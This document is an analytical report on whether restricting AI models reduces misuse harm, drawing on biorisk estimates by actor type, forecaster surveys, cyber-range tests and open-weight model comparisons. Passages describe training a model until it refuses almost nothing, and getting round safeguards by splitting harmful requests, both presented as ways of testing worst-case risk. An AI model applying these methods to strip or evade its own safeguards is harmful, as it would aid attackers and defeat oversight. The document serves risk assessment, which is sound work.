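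The harm ratio would probably differ between scenarios. For sabotage of large infrastructure, Claude consistently described the AI of late 2025 as unable to help much with sophisticated exploits, but predicted that a model that could solve every benchmark task would help. If so, an alternative that remained at the 2025 level would have a low harm ratio for sabotage and a higher one for phishing, where weaker models already help. Distinguishing current models would require harder benchmarks, since Anterola and colleagues report that leading models already solve about 93% of Cybench.

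## Expert estimates of biological risk by type of actor

Most of the harm in the cyber estimates comes from millions of small crimes, whereas a deliberate epidemic would be a single rare event that might kill millions of people. No terrorist has yet caused one, so analysts have no record of losses and must rely on expert judgement about who could carry out such an attack and who would want to. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the available research and found that studies of AI's effect on this risk were at an early stage and often speculative.

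*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a GovAI report, turns these judgements into numbers that others can dispute. It covers only lone actors, meaning one to five people who take no direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and counts only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people within three years. It excludes states, larger groups and agents that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax.

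### Six inputs and three types of actor

The model multiplies six numbers:

Expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × share who try each year × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

Operational success means managing everything outside the laboratory, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. Righetti estimates the first four inputs separately for people with a PhD in laboratory ("wet-lab") biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. Each group includes only people who could afford the equipment.

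Righetti then compares a baseline without further AI progress with a scenario in which AI passes two thresholds. In a controlled trial, AI would have to raise the share of STEM graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by ten percentage points, from about 1% to 11%. It would also have to help STEM graduates write attack plans that a panel of security specialists scores 7 out of 9. Teams with only internet access scored 3.5 in a 2023 study. The scenario assumes no additional safeguards. Where an input changes, the table shows the baseline value first.

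| | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | about two-thirds | about a quarter | about a quarter |
| People who try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of an attack in the baseline | 0.35% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
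| Factor by which AI multiplies that chance | 2 | 22 | 20 |

The last row follows from the changes in the rows above it and is not Righetti's own. Operational success stays the same because Righetti assumes that two effects roughly cancel. AI would help people plan, but the many people it newly enables to succeed in the laboratory would be less capable on average than the few who can do so today.

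For all three types of actor, Righetti assumes a 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic (90% interval 10% to 40%) and 2.5 million deaths if it does (90% interval 100,000 to 10 million).

Righetti ran 100,000 simulations that drew each input from its plausible range. In the median result, the number of people who could carry out an attack rises from 89,000 (90% interval 23,000 to 405,000) to 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million). The yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. Multiplying the central values in the table will not give these totals, because the median of simulated products need not equal the product of the medians.

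Education statistics show roughly how many people have a given degree, but estimates of the share who would try to cause an epidemic are close to guesses. For STEM graduates, Righetti's comparisons with past cases of terrorism suggest about 0.01 per million a year, while a comparison with attempts to assassinate US presidents suggests 0.1. Public records may also miss most attempts. Some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people in the US who intend to use ricin, a poison, is more than 30 times the number of public incidents.

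### How the reviewers' estimates differed

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. They first read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, which may have moved their estimates closer to Righetti's. The table gives Righetti's estimates and the reviewers' medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | Righetti | All 11 reviewers | The six experts |
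|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, AI scenario | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, baseline | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 5,000 (58–237,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, AI scenario | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

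Righetti describes the reviewers' results as similar, which is true relative to the width of the intervals. But a decision about a restriction depends on the increase in risk, and those estimates differ more. The median chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold in Righetti's estimates and threefold in the experts'. Expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year for Righetti and 2,000 for the experts. A developer weighing a restriction against its drawbacks could reach opposite conclusions from these two figures.

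Part of the gap comes from how many people AI would enable. The experts' median estimate of the number of capable people rises from 75,000 to 350,000 with AI, well short of Righetti's 981,000. One reviewer did not expect AI to solve the technical problems for a lone actor at all, while another thought AI might have a stronger effect than most people believe. Reviewers also disagreed about motivation. Righetti assumes that twice as many STEM graduates and others would try if AI made success more likely, but three reviewers chose not to raise those numbers.

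### Which actors account for the increase

In the baseline, biology PhDs are the most likely attackers even though they are by far the smallest group. They are 20 times as likely as STEM graduates to succeed in the laboratory, and Righetti assumes they are 10 times as likely to try. The reviewers disagreed about the second assumption. Four thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, and two argued the opposite.

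The increase from AI comes mainly from people without a biology PhD. AI doubles the risk from PhDs, so even if they accounted for the entire baseline of 0.15%, they would add only 0.15 of the 0.9 percentage points by which the total rises. Medians do not add up exactly, but this suggests that at least five-sixths of the increase comes from the other two types. STEM graduates contribute more than the third group because their baseline risk is about twice as high and AI multiplies both groups' risk by a similar factor.

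A restriction that mainly stops novices could therefore remove most of the risk that AI adds in this model, if the novices have no good alternative. It would not change the baseline risk, much of which comes from PhDs who can already do the work. The novices' substitution rate matters more here than the skilled actors', unlike in the invented example with two types of actor.

Righetti's model has no substitution rate. In its scenario, people can use the best AI systems available from any developer, so the 0.9 points are the combined effect of all developers' models, not the amount that one developer's restriction would avert.

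The structure of the risk model suggests that an alternative providing half of the restricted AI model's gains in ability and motivation would add less than half as much risk, because the two multiply each other. If the alternative raised STEM graduates' laboratory success to 6% instead of 11%, and made 50% more of them try instead of twice as many, their risk would rise ninefold instead of 22-fold. The harm ratio, which is the alternative's added risk divided by the restricted model's, would be 38%. Righetti finds the same interaction in expected deaths. Raising only the graduates' laboratory success to 10% leaves the total below 10,000 a year, and raising only the share who try to one per million leaves it below 33,000. Raising both brings it above 100,000.

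#### Severity by actor type

The conclusion about novices depends on Righetti's assumption that an epidemic would be equally deadly whoever started it. Several reviewers disputed that assumption. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought the chance of an attack turning into an epidemic varied by type of actor, and one reviewer expected PhDs to be able to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as STEM graduates.

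A much smaller difference in deaths per attack would change which group accounts for most of the added deaths. By the central estimates, people without a biology PhD account for roughly nine times as much of the added chance of an attack as PhDs do. If attacks by PhDs killed ten times as many people on average, PhDs would account for slightly more than half of the added deaths, so a restriction that stopped only novices would prevent less than half of them. The factor of nine is rough, because the 90% interval for the PhDs' baseline chance of an attack runs from 0.02% to 6%.

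In another of Righetti's scenarios, AI or other tools also help identify more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3% (0.17% to 14.63%), but expected deaths reach 52,000 a year (4,000 to 985,000), mainly because deaths per epidemic rise from 2.5 million to 10 million. The number of people able to attack does not change. In this scenario, a developer could avert a large share of the harm by withholding information that helps identify more dangerous viruses, even from people who already have the laboratory skills.

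#### How long people would persist

Righetti's estimates also provide an input to the AISI model of delay, which depends on how long people will keep trying. Of those willing to spend one month on an attempt, Righetti estimates that 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. On these figures, a safeguard that stretched three months of work to six would stop half of the people who would otherwise have kept trying long enough to finish.

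The surveyed forecasters thought that a STEM graduate without new AI help would have a 0.8% chance of laboratory success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Combined with their estimates of persistence, these figures imply that those who spend at least a year would account for 63% of the graduates' successes. Righetti concludes that AI would have to speed up novices a great deal to have a large effect, because most would stop within three to six months. For the same reason, even an imperfect safeguard could stop many novices if it delayed them that long, though it would do less against the few willing to spend years.

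### Forecasts with and without safeguards

The forecasts of persistence and laboratory success come from a larger survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The survey covered 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. Righetti co-wrote the survey and used its answers to set some of the model's inputs, so agreement between the survey and the model is not independent confirmation.

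The survey asked for the probability in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. That death toll is higher than Righetti's threshold of 10,000, but the question covers every kind of actor and, as Righetti notes, laboratory accidents. The experts' medians were as follows.

| Condition | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
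| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and DNA-order screening | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the generalists gave similar answers on how AI capabilities would change the risk. The experts' estimate also rose to around 1.5% for several other capabilities.

The 0.4% estimate assumes two measures. The first requires the most advanced AI models to be closed rather than open-weight and adds protections against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The second is a legal requirement in major economies that companies selling synthetic DNA and similar material screen both customers and orders. Together, they lowered the median estimate by 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added. They also brought the estimated risk close to baseline when the experts assumed that AI enabled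 only 10% of non-experts.

This reduction starts from 1.25%, not the more widely quoted 1.5%. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives 1.5% and then 0.4% but omits 1.25%, and it refers to "LLM safeguards" without mentioning closed weights. A reader could easily take the 0.4% as evidence that one company's refusals remove nearly all of the added risk.

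The survey instead describes a restriction on every developer of advanced models. A blocked person could not switch to a new open-weight model, and all hosted models would have protections, so both the substitution rate and the harm ratio would be low. If only one developer restricted its models, and 80% of the added risk remained because people switched to others, the yearly risk would fall only from 1.25% to about 1.06%.

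DNA-order screening, like other defences, works regardless of which model a person used. The 0.4% estimate reflects both screening and the AI measures, so a developer cannot attribute the whole reduction to restrictions on models.

Neither assumption describes current conditions well. Moonshot and other companies still publish the parameters of powerful models. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* reports that screening in the US remained largely voluntary for decades, without binding enforcement. The Biden administration tied federal research funding to the use of compliant suppliers, and a Trump administration order emphasised enforcement and wider coverage. But campaigners were still asking for mandatory screening in a 2026 open letter, which *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) cites.

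### The forecasters' record

Nobody can check these risk estimates against events within a useful time. If the true chance of an epidemic were 0.15% a year, a decade would pass without one 98.5% of the time, and if it were 1%, about 90% of the time. We can check the forecasters only on questions that resolve sooner, and on those they have made large errors.

Most participants in the 2025 survey thought that AI would not match the top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the team by April 2025, before the survey results were published. AI had probably also met another of the survey's conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

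Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk for 2028 is now about 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed 77 forecasters later in 2025, their median for a similar event was 0.3%, the same as the old baseline. In that survey, Parry and colleagues used a slightly broader definition that also counted outbreaks causing at least $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the estimate if anything. The two panels were different, and some members of the later one may not have known about the test result. Even so, expert estimates did not rise after the threshold was passed, as the earlier answers implied they would, which is a reason not to treat 1.5% as an estimate of today's risk.

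A high test score may be weaker evidence of danger than the experts had supposed. Anthropic, whose models also exceed expert scores on the virology test, says that scores on such tests are not enough to judge how much AI adds to biological risk.

The later survey also asked people to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, and they overestimated how much AI would help. Their median prediction was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI as well, but the trial found no significant benefit from AI. The 30 superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the 30 biosecurity experts fell in between. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for preferring generalists. It does suggest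 that laboratory expertise does not guarantee a good estimate of what novices can do in a laboratory.

This second error matters more for judging a restriction, because Righetti's scenario and the survey's safeguard scenario both start from AI that greatly improves novices' laboratory success. If experts overestimate that improvement, they will also overestimate how much risk a restriction on novices would avert. The error does not affect Righetti's calculation of the effects of a ten-point gain, but it makes the timing of such a gain less certain.

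Learning the trial's result changed the forecasters' estimates only modestly. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk in 2028, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 people with the most accurate predictions started lower, at 0.18%, and ended at 0.10%. The estimates also converged, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers too, so their agreement is not necessarily a sign of accuracy.

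The forecasters still thought a large benefit to novices would be dangerous. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.3% if half of the participants in a future trial succeeded at the core tasks, close to the earlier survey's 1.25% for AI that enabled half of non-experts. They did not expect such a high success rate soon. After seeing the result, they predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If so, the gain from AI would still be below the ten points in Righetti's scenario at the end of the decade. But most participants in the earlier survey had also expected that AI would not pass the virology test before then.

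## Tests comparing restricted models with available alternatives

Righetti's scenario and the forecasters' answers both start from an assumption about how much AI helps people. Tests can replace part of that assumption with a measurement. If testers give a restricted model and its best alternative the same tasks, the results are evidence about the harm ratio r. Developers and government institutes now make such comparisons for hacking. In biology, most of the effort has instead gone into measuring how much AI helps compared with the internet alone.

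### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The earliest detailed example dates from August 2025, when OpenAI was deciding whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss. The model's refusals would offer little protection, because anyone who downloaded it could train them away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the model as an attacker might. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, with little loss of general ability. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

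"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" compared a retrained version of gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get from a closed model by defeating its safeguards or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts.

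On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on practical laboratory knowledge and scored lower on the other three. Its lead over the open models was small, and was statistically significant only on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting. It was about level with Kimi K2 on laboratory knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model at finding errors in protocols, and indistinguishable from all three open models on long questions about biological threats. In separate tests with SecureBio, it scored three to five points above DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

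The hacking results were less worrying. Training on 264 competition problems barely improved gpt-oss, and no version of the model beat o3. None of the models tested, including o3, could complete an attack on OpenAI's simulated networks without hints.

The restriction under consideration was withholding the model from publication. A person denied gpt-oss could have downloaded one of the other three and done about as well on most of the biology tests, so on this evidence r was close to one. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the added risk was small, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release. They had given the comparison with existing models more weight than in earlier releases because OpenAI would have no meaningful way to intervene after release. They also warned of risk creep, in which small increases in risk add up over a series of such releases.

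"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" probably overstated what gpt-oss added over other open models, because the researchers retrained only gpt-oss and the others might also have improved with retraining. The paper's estimate of how dangerous gpt-oss could become is less reliable, because the researchers had little training data and used simple tools. A determined attacker might get more out of the model than they did.

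The finding is now mainly of interest for its method, because every model in the comparison is obsolete and the earlier reassuring evidence about open-weight models is out of date. As late as November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model and trailed leading US models, particularly in cyber capabilities. Eight months later, another open-weight model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network.

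### Simulated attacks on a corporate network

That attack took place on "The Last Ones", a simulated network of about 20 computers built by AISI. An attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI usually gives each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each (tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes).

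AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results for GPT-5.5 and for a later version of Mythos Preview, which did better. The figures for Kimi K3 and the best closed model come from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AISI doesn't publish confidence intervals for these counts, so the intervals in the table are calculated from the counts alone and treat the attempts as independent.

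| Model | Weights | Full completions | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | Closed | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Closed | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Best closed model by July 2026 | Closed | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 1 of 10 | 0–45% |

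Ten attempts are too few to rank models of similar ability. If GPT-5.5 and the later Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as large as six completions against three would still occur more than a third of the time. Anterola and colleagues based their dollar estimates of cyber harm on a GPT-5.5 success rate of two in ten, but AISI reports three in ten. Using AISI's figure would raise the harm ratio for their third tier of attackers from a third to a half.

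The number of steps completed gives a finer measure. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, reached step 11, and the leading US models reached step 28.5. The first version of Mythos Preview had averaged 22. UK AISI and CAISI ran the US models with their safeguards switched off. This is the right comparison for estimating r, because the denominator is what people could do with the model if nobody restricted it. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

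The two institutes also tested whether models could turn known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading US models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none. Kimi K3's result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 9%. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, is more favourable to the model. Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3 and found it strong on self-contained tasks, including forging certificates, exploiting browsers and breaking into several machines in turn.

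None of these figures measures the probability of a successful attack on a real company, because the simulation has no defenders, doesn't penalise actions that would set off alarms, contains a deliberately placed route to the goal and begins after the attacker has got in.

### A developer that trimmed its own model

In October 2026 Moonshot published a rare comparison of one model with and without a restriction. The company had noticed that its new Kimi K3.1 Pro became better at exploiting software flaws as training progressed. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

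Moonshot then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. The version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the version Moonshot released solved 81.0%. Their predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

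The filtering therefore removed 9.5 of the 57.5 points that the new model had gained, or about a sixth. The same result can be described as a doubling of the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which sounds larger. For someone a closed model has refused, the best open alternative's score on this test rose from 33% to 81%. Moonshot's release raised r, but by less than it would have without the filtering.

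The effect may have been small because Moonshot filtered late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started with whatever hacking knowledge Kimi K3 had. Similarly, OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Stricter filtering from the beginning of training could still have a larger effect.

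The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* quotes Moonshot's aim of not publishing weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of cyber capability. The company defends releasing K3.1 Pro by saying it remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier points out that outsiders can't check this, because the comparison uses Moonshot's internal test. UK AISI and CAISI's published assessment covers Kimi K3, not K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's figures also describe the model as released, whereas Wallace and colleagues would put the missing material back and measure again.

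### How far open-weight models trail

The newest estimate of the overall gap between open-weight and closed models is from 3 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) scored models on one general index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best open-weight model from a US company, was 177 days behind.

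The leader's lag had been only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so the figure depends partly on the measurement date. Lags at release have not declined steadily. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

For cyber skills alone, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from self-contained tasks and the seven-month figure from simulated networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has few of them. Kimi K3's results can support either a short or a long estimate, because it finished "The Last Ones" about three months after the first closed model did but still completed fewer steps on average than that model.

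Any such estimate also depends on the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to judge models of every period by a single set of benchmarks, since each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Raschka chose a single index to put old and new models on the same scale. Among closed models, he counts only those the public could use. A capability that a developer withholds doesn't appear in his data until someone releases it, so open models may trail the most restricted systems by more than 93 days.

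How much less an alternative can do depends on the pace of progress as well as its lag in months. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could handle was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model five months behind can handle tasks about half as long. If progress speeds up while open models' lag stays the same, the difference in capability grows and r may fall.

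### Why a ratio of scores is not a harm ratio

Dividing one model's score by the other's is an unreliable way to estimate r, as the results for Kimi K3 show. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a figure of 76.2% for the leading US models.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps in the simulated network | 17 | 28.5 | 0.60 |
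| Overall score for exploiting V8 flaws | 32.2% | 76.2% | 0.42 |
| Full completions of the simulated network (best US model) | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 | 0 |

If every blocked attacker switched to Kimi K3, restricting the US models would remove 40% of their uplift according to the first row and all of it according to the last. Which estimate is better depends on the attacker's skill. A skilled intruder who gets stuck with Kimi K3 at step 17 may be able to do the next step by hand, so even 0.6 could understate the share of uplift that remains. A novice who gets stuck there may gain nothing from the first 17 steps, so the ratio of completions is probably more accurate.

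Scores also include what people could do without any AI, which uplift excludes. Suppose a group of attackers would succeed at 50% of a set of tasks unaided, 60% with the alternative and 90% with the restricted model. The ratio of the two scores with AI is 0.67. But the alternative adds 10 points and the restricted model adds 40, so r is 0.25 if harm rises in proportion to success.

A test that has become too easy causes the opposite error. On AISI's longest self-contained tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded every time and GPT-5.5 nearly every time. Once an alternative can do the same, the ratio on those tasks will be one, even if the models differ greatly on harder tasks.

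Price also matters, because expected harm depends on the number of attempts. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra attempts help if failures are random, but not if the model gets stuck at the same step each time. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to solve three-quarters of their professional-level hacking problems. They thought that well-resourced attackers might manage that many tries when searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone hoping to stay unnoticed on a live system.

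Testers may also underrate the alternative. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and says that it probably underestimates them slightly. Attackers can retrain such models, combine them with specialised tools or find someone who has already done so. How far they get depends on their skill and money, which many tests leave unstated. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that testers specify six things about the assumed attacker in advance:

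- technical sophistication
- knowledge of the field
- organisation
- infrastructure
- money
- time.

Wallace and colleagues' test was unusually explicit by that standard, but it described a well-funded team. It would therefore give a poor estimate of r for someone who downloads the first uncensored model they find in a search.

### What trials with novices measure

Benchmarks usually test a model working alone, but harm in biology requires a person to act on the model's answers. Trials with people therefore provide more relevant inputs for the equation. Their results so far depend heavily on whether participants do computer-based tasks or laboratory work.

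In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. They also did worse than the AI models did alone, so they did not make full use of the models' help.

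In the laboratory, the effect is small or absent. The main evidence is still the trial by Hong and colleagues for the research organisation Active Site, in which only about four people with AI and five without it finished the core tasks. Across the individual tasks, the estimated effect was a 1.42-fold improvement with AI, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) describes a much smaller trial, in which ten novices tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. AI seemed to help somewhat, but the difference was not statistically significant.

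Studies of planning suggest that people who already know some biology may gain more from AI. In 2024, OpenAI tested whether a version of GPT-4 helped 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answer questions more accurately. On a ten-point scale, the biologists scored 0.88 points higher with AI and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Later models had a clearer effect. In a trial reported in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (2026), 33 biologists with doctorates wrote protocols for catastrophic scenarios. Those with AI earned 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those without it, but even the best protocols were not fully workable. No comparable trial seems to have tested experienced biologists in the laboratory.

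The control groups in these trials generally had the internet but no AI. This comparison can test whether AI adds danger and provide an estimate of U for the models tested. It can't provide an estimate of r, because a person whom Claude or ChatGPT refuses to help in December 2026 can still use an open-weight model. If a trial found that a restricted model raised novices' success from 5% to 20%, a developer might credit its safeguards with preventing the whole 15-point increase. The reduction due to the safeguards could be close to 15 points or close to zero, depending on how well the same novices would do with the open-weight model.

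### A trial with three groups

Measuring r would take one more group. All participants would have the internet. One group would have nothing else, another would also have the best available alternative, and the last would have the restricted model with its safeguards off. If AI changes only the chance of success, the harm ratio is

r = (success with the alternative − success with the internet) / (success with the restricted model − success with the internet)

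With success rates of 5%, 11% and 20%, r would be 6/15, or 0.4. Dividing 11 by 20 would give 0.55 and make the restriction look less useful than it is.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), an early study of roughly this form, compared attack plans by people who had only the internet with plans by people who also had one of two AI models. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans, and plans made with the other scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both models sometimes refused to help. The study was too small to compare the two models with each other, and it was not designed to treat one as a substitute for the other.

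The group with the alternative needs the most careful design. Its members should have whatever a blocked person could use, which might be several open-weight models with their refusals removed, plus the public version of the restricted model. If the organisers install everything and explain how it works, the trial measures r for people who have already found an alternative. If participants have to find and set up their own, some will fail, and the result will be closer to s × r. Even then, testing paid volunteers on harmless tasks would reveal little about how hard a terrorist would search for an alternative.

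Such a trial would have to be large. With the success rates above and 77 people in each group, about as many as in Active Site's trial, the 95% interval for r would run from below zero to nearly one. Narrowing it to about ±0.2 would take about 625 people per group, for a total of 12 times as many participants as Active Site had. If the restricted model gave no uplift, as on the core tasks in Active Site's trial, the formula would divide by roughly zero, and no sample would be large enough to estimate r. But the developer would then have learned something more useful, that withholding the model from such people prevents little harm of this kind.

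Organisers could recruit fewer people if they measured how many steps participants complete or how long each step takes, since everyone contributes data on those and only a few people finish. They could also use Active Site's existing results for the middle group instead of recruiting a new one. Its participants had the leading models of mid-2025, which today's best open-weight models outperform on general tests, so repeating the study with a current restricted model would give a rough comparison. However, the two sets of novices might differ in important ways, and today's open models may well help more than the mid-2025 models did.

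By the time a trial reports its results, blocked users might already have a better alternative than the one it tested. Active Site's laboratory work alone took eight weeks, and the best open-weight model is now about three months behind the public frontier.

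## Where demand went after AI restrictions

Tests and trials can show how much an alternative helps the people who use it, but not how many blocked people would use it. An estimate of the substitution rate s has to come from what people do after a restriction. AI companies publish plenty of data on usage and banned accounts, but apart from individual cases such as the virology platform, the published data do not show where malicious users go after a model blocks them.

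### The June 2026 withdrawal

The largest restriction so far began on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the company received a US government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including those it employed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for every customer, because it could not otherwise be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the replies stopped at 9:59 p.m.

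Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how access returned in stages. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's services on 1 July and later to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. It had a stricter classifier, which also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July and needed usage credits after that.

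Before the order, Fable 5's classifiers were already blocking many dangerous requests, and Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to selected partners for defensive work. Most of the activity that the order stopped on 12 June was therefore legitimate, whereas s describes attempts at harmful use.

The episode provides some evidence about the harm ratio r for one narrow use. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration. For that behaviour r would be close to one, and a blocked user could have found a substitute among Anthropic's own models. Anthropic opposed the order and had an interest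 in this result. The result also doesn't apply to the more advanced attacks that Mythos 5 can carry out.

### Traffic during the withdrawal

OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, publishes how many tokens each model processes. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal blog, concluded from these data that the share Anthropic lost while Fable 5 was offline went mainly to GLM, the model family of the Chinese developer Z.AI. The last column below adds up the post's figures for three companies.

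| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic | GLM | Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8, before the launch | 19.1% | 0% | 33.0% |
| 9–15, launch and order | 20.7% | 0% | 32.3% |
| 16–22, offline | 17.7% | 4.7% | 29.7% |
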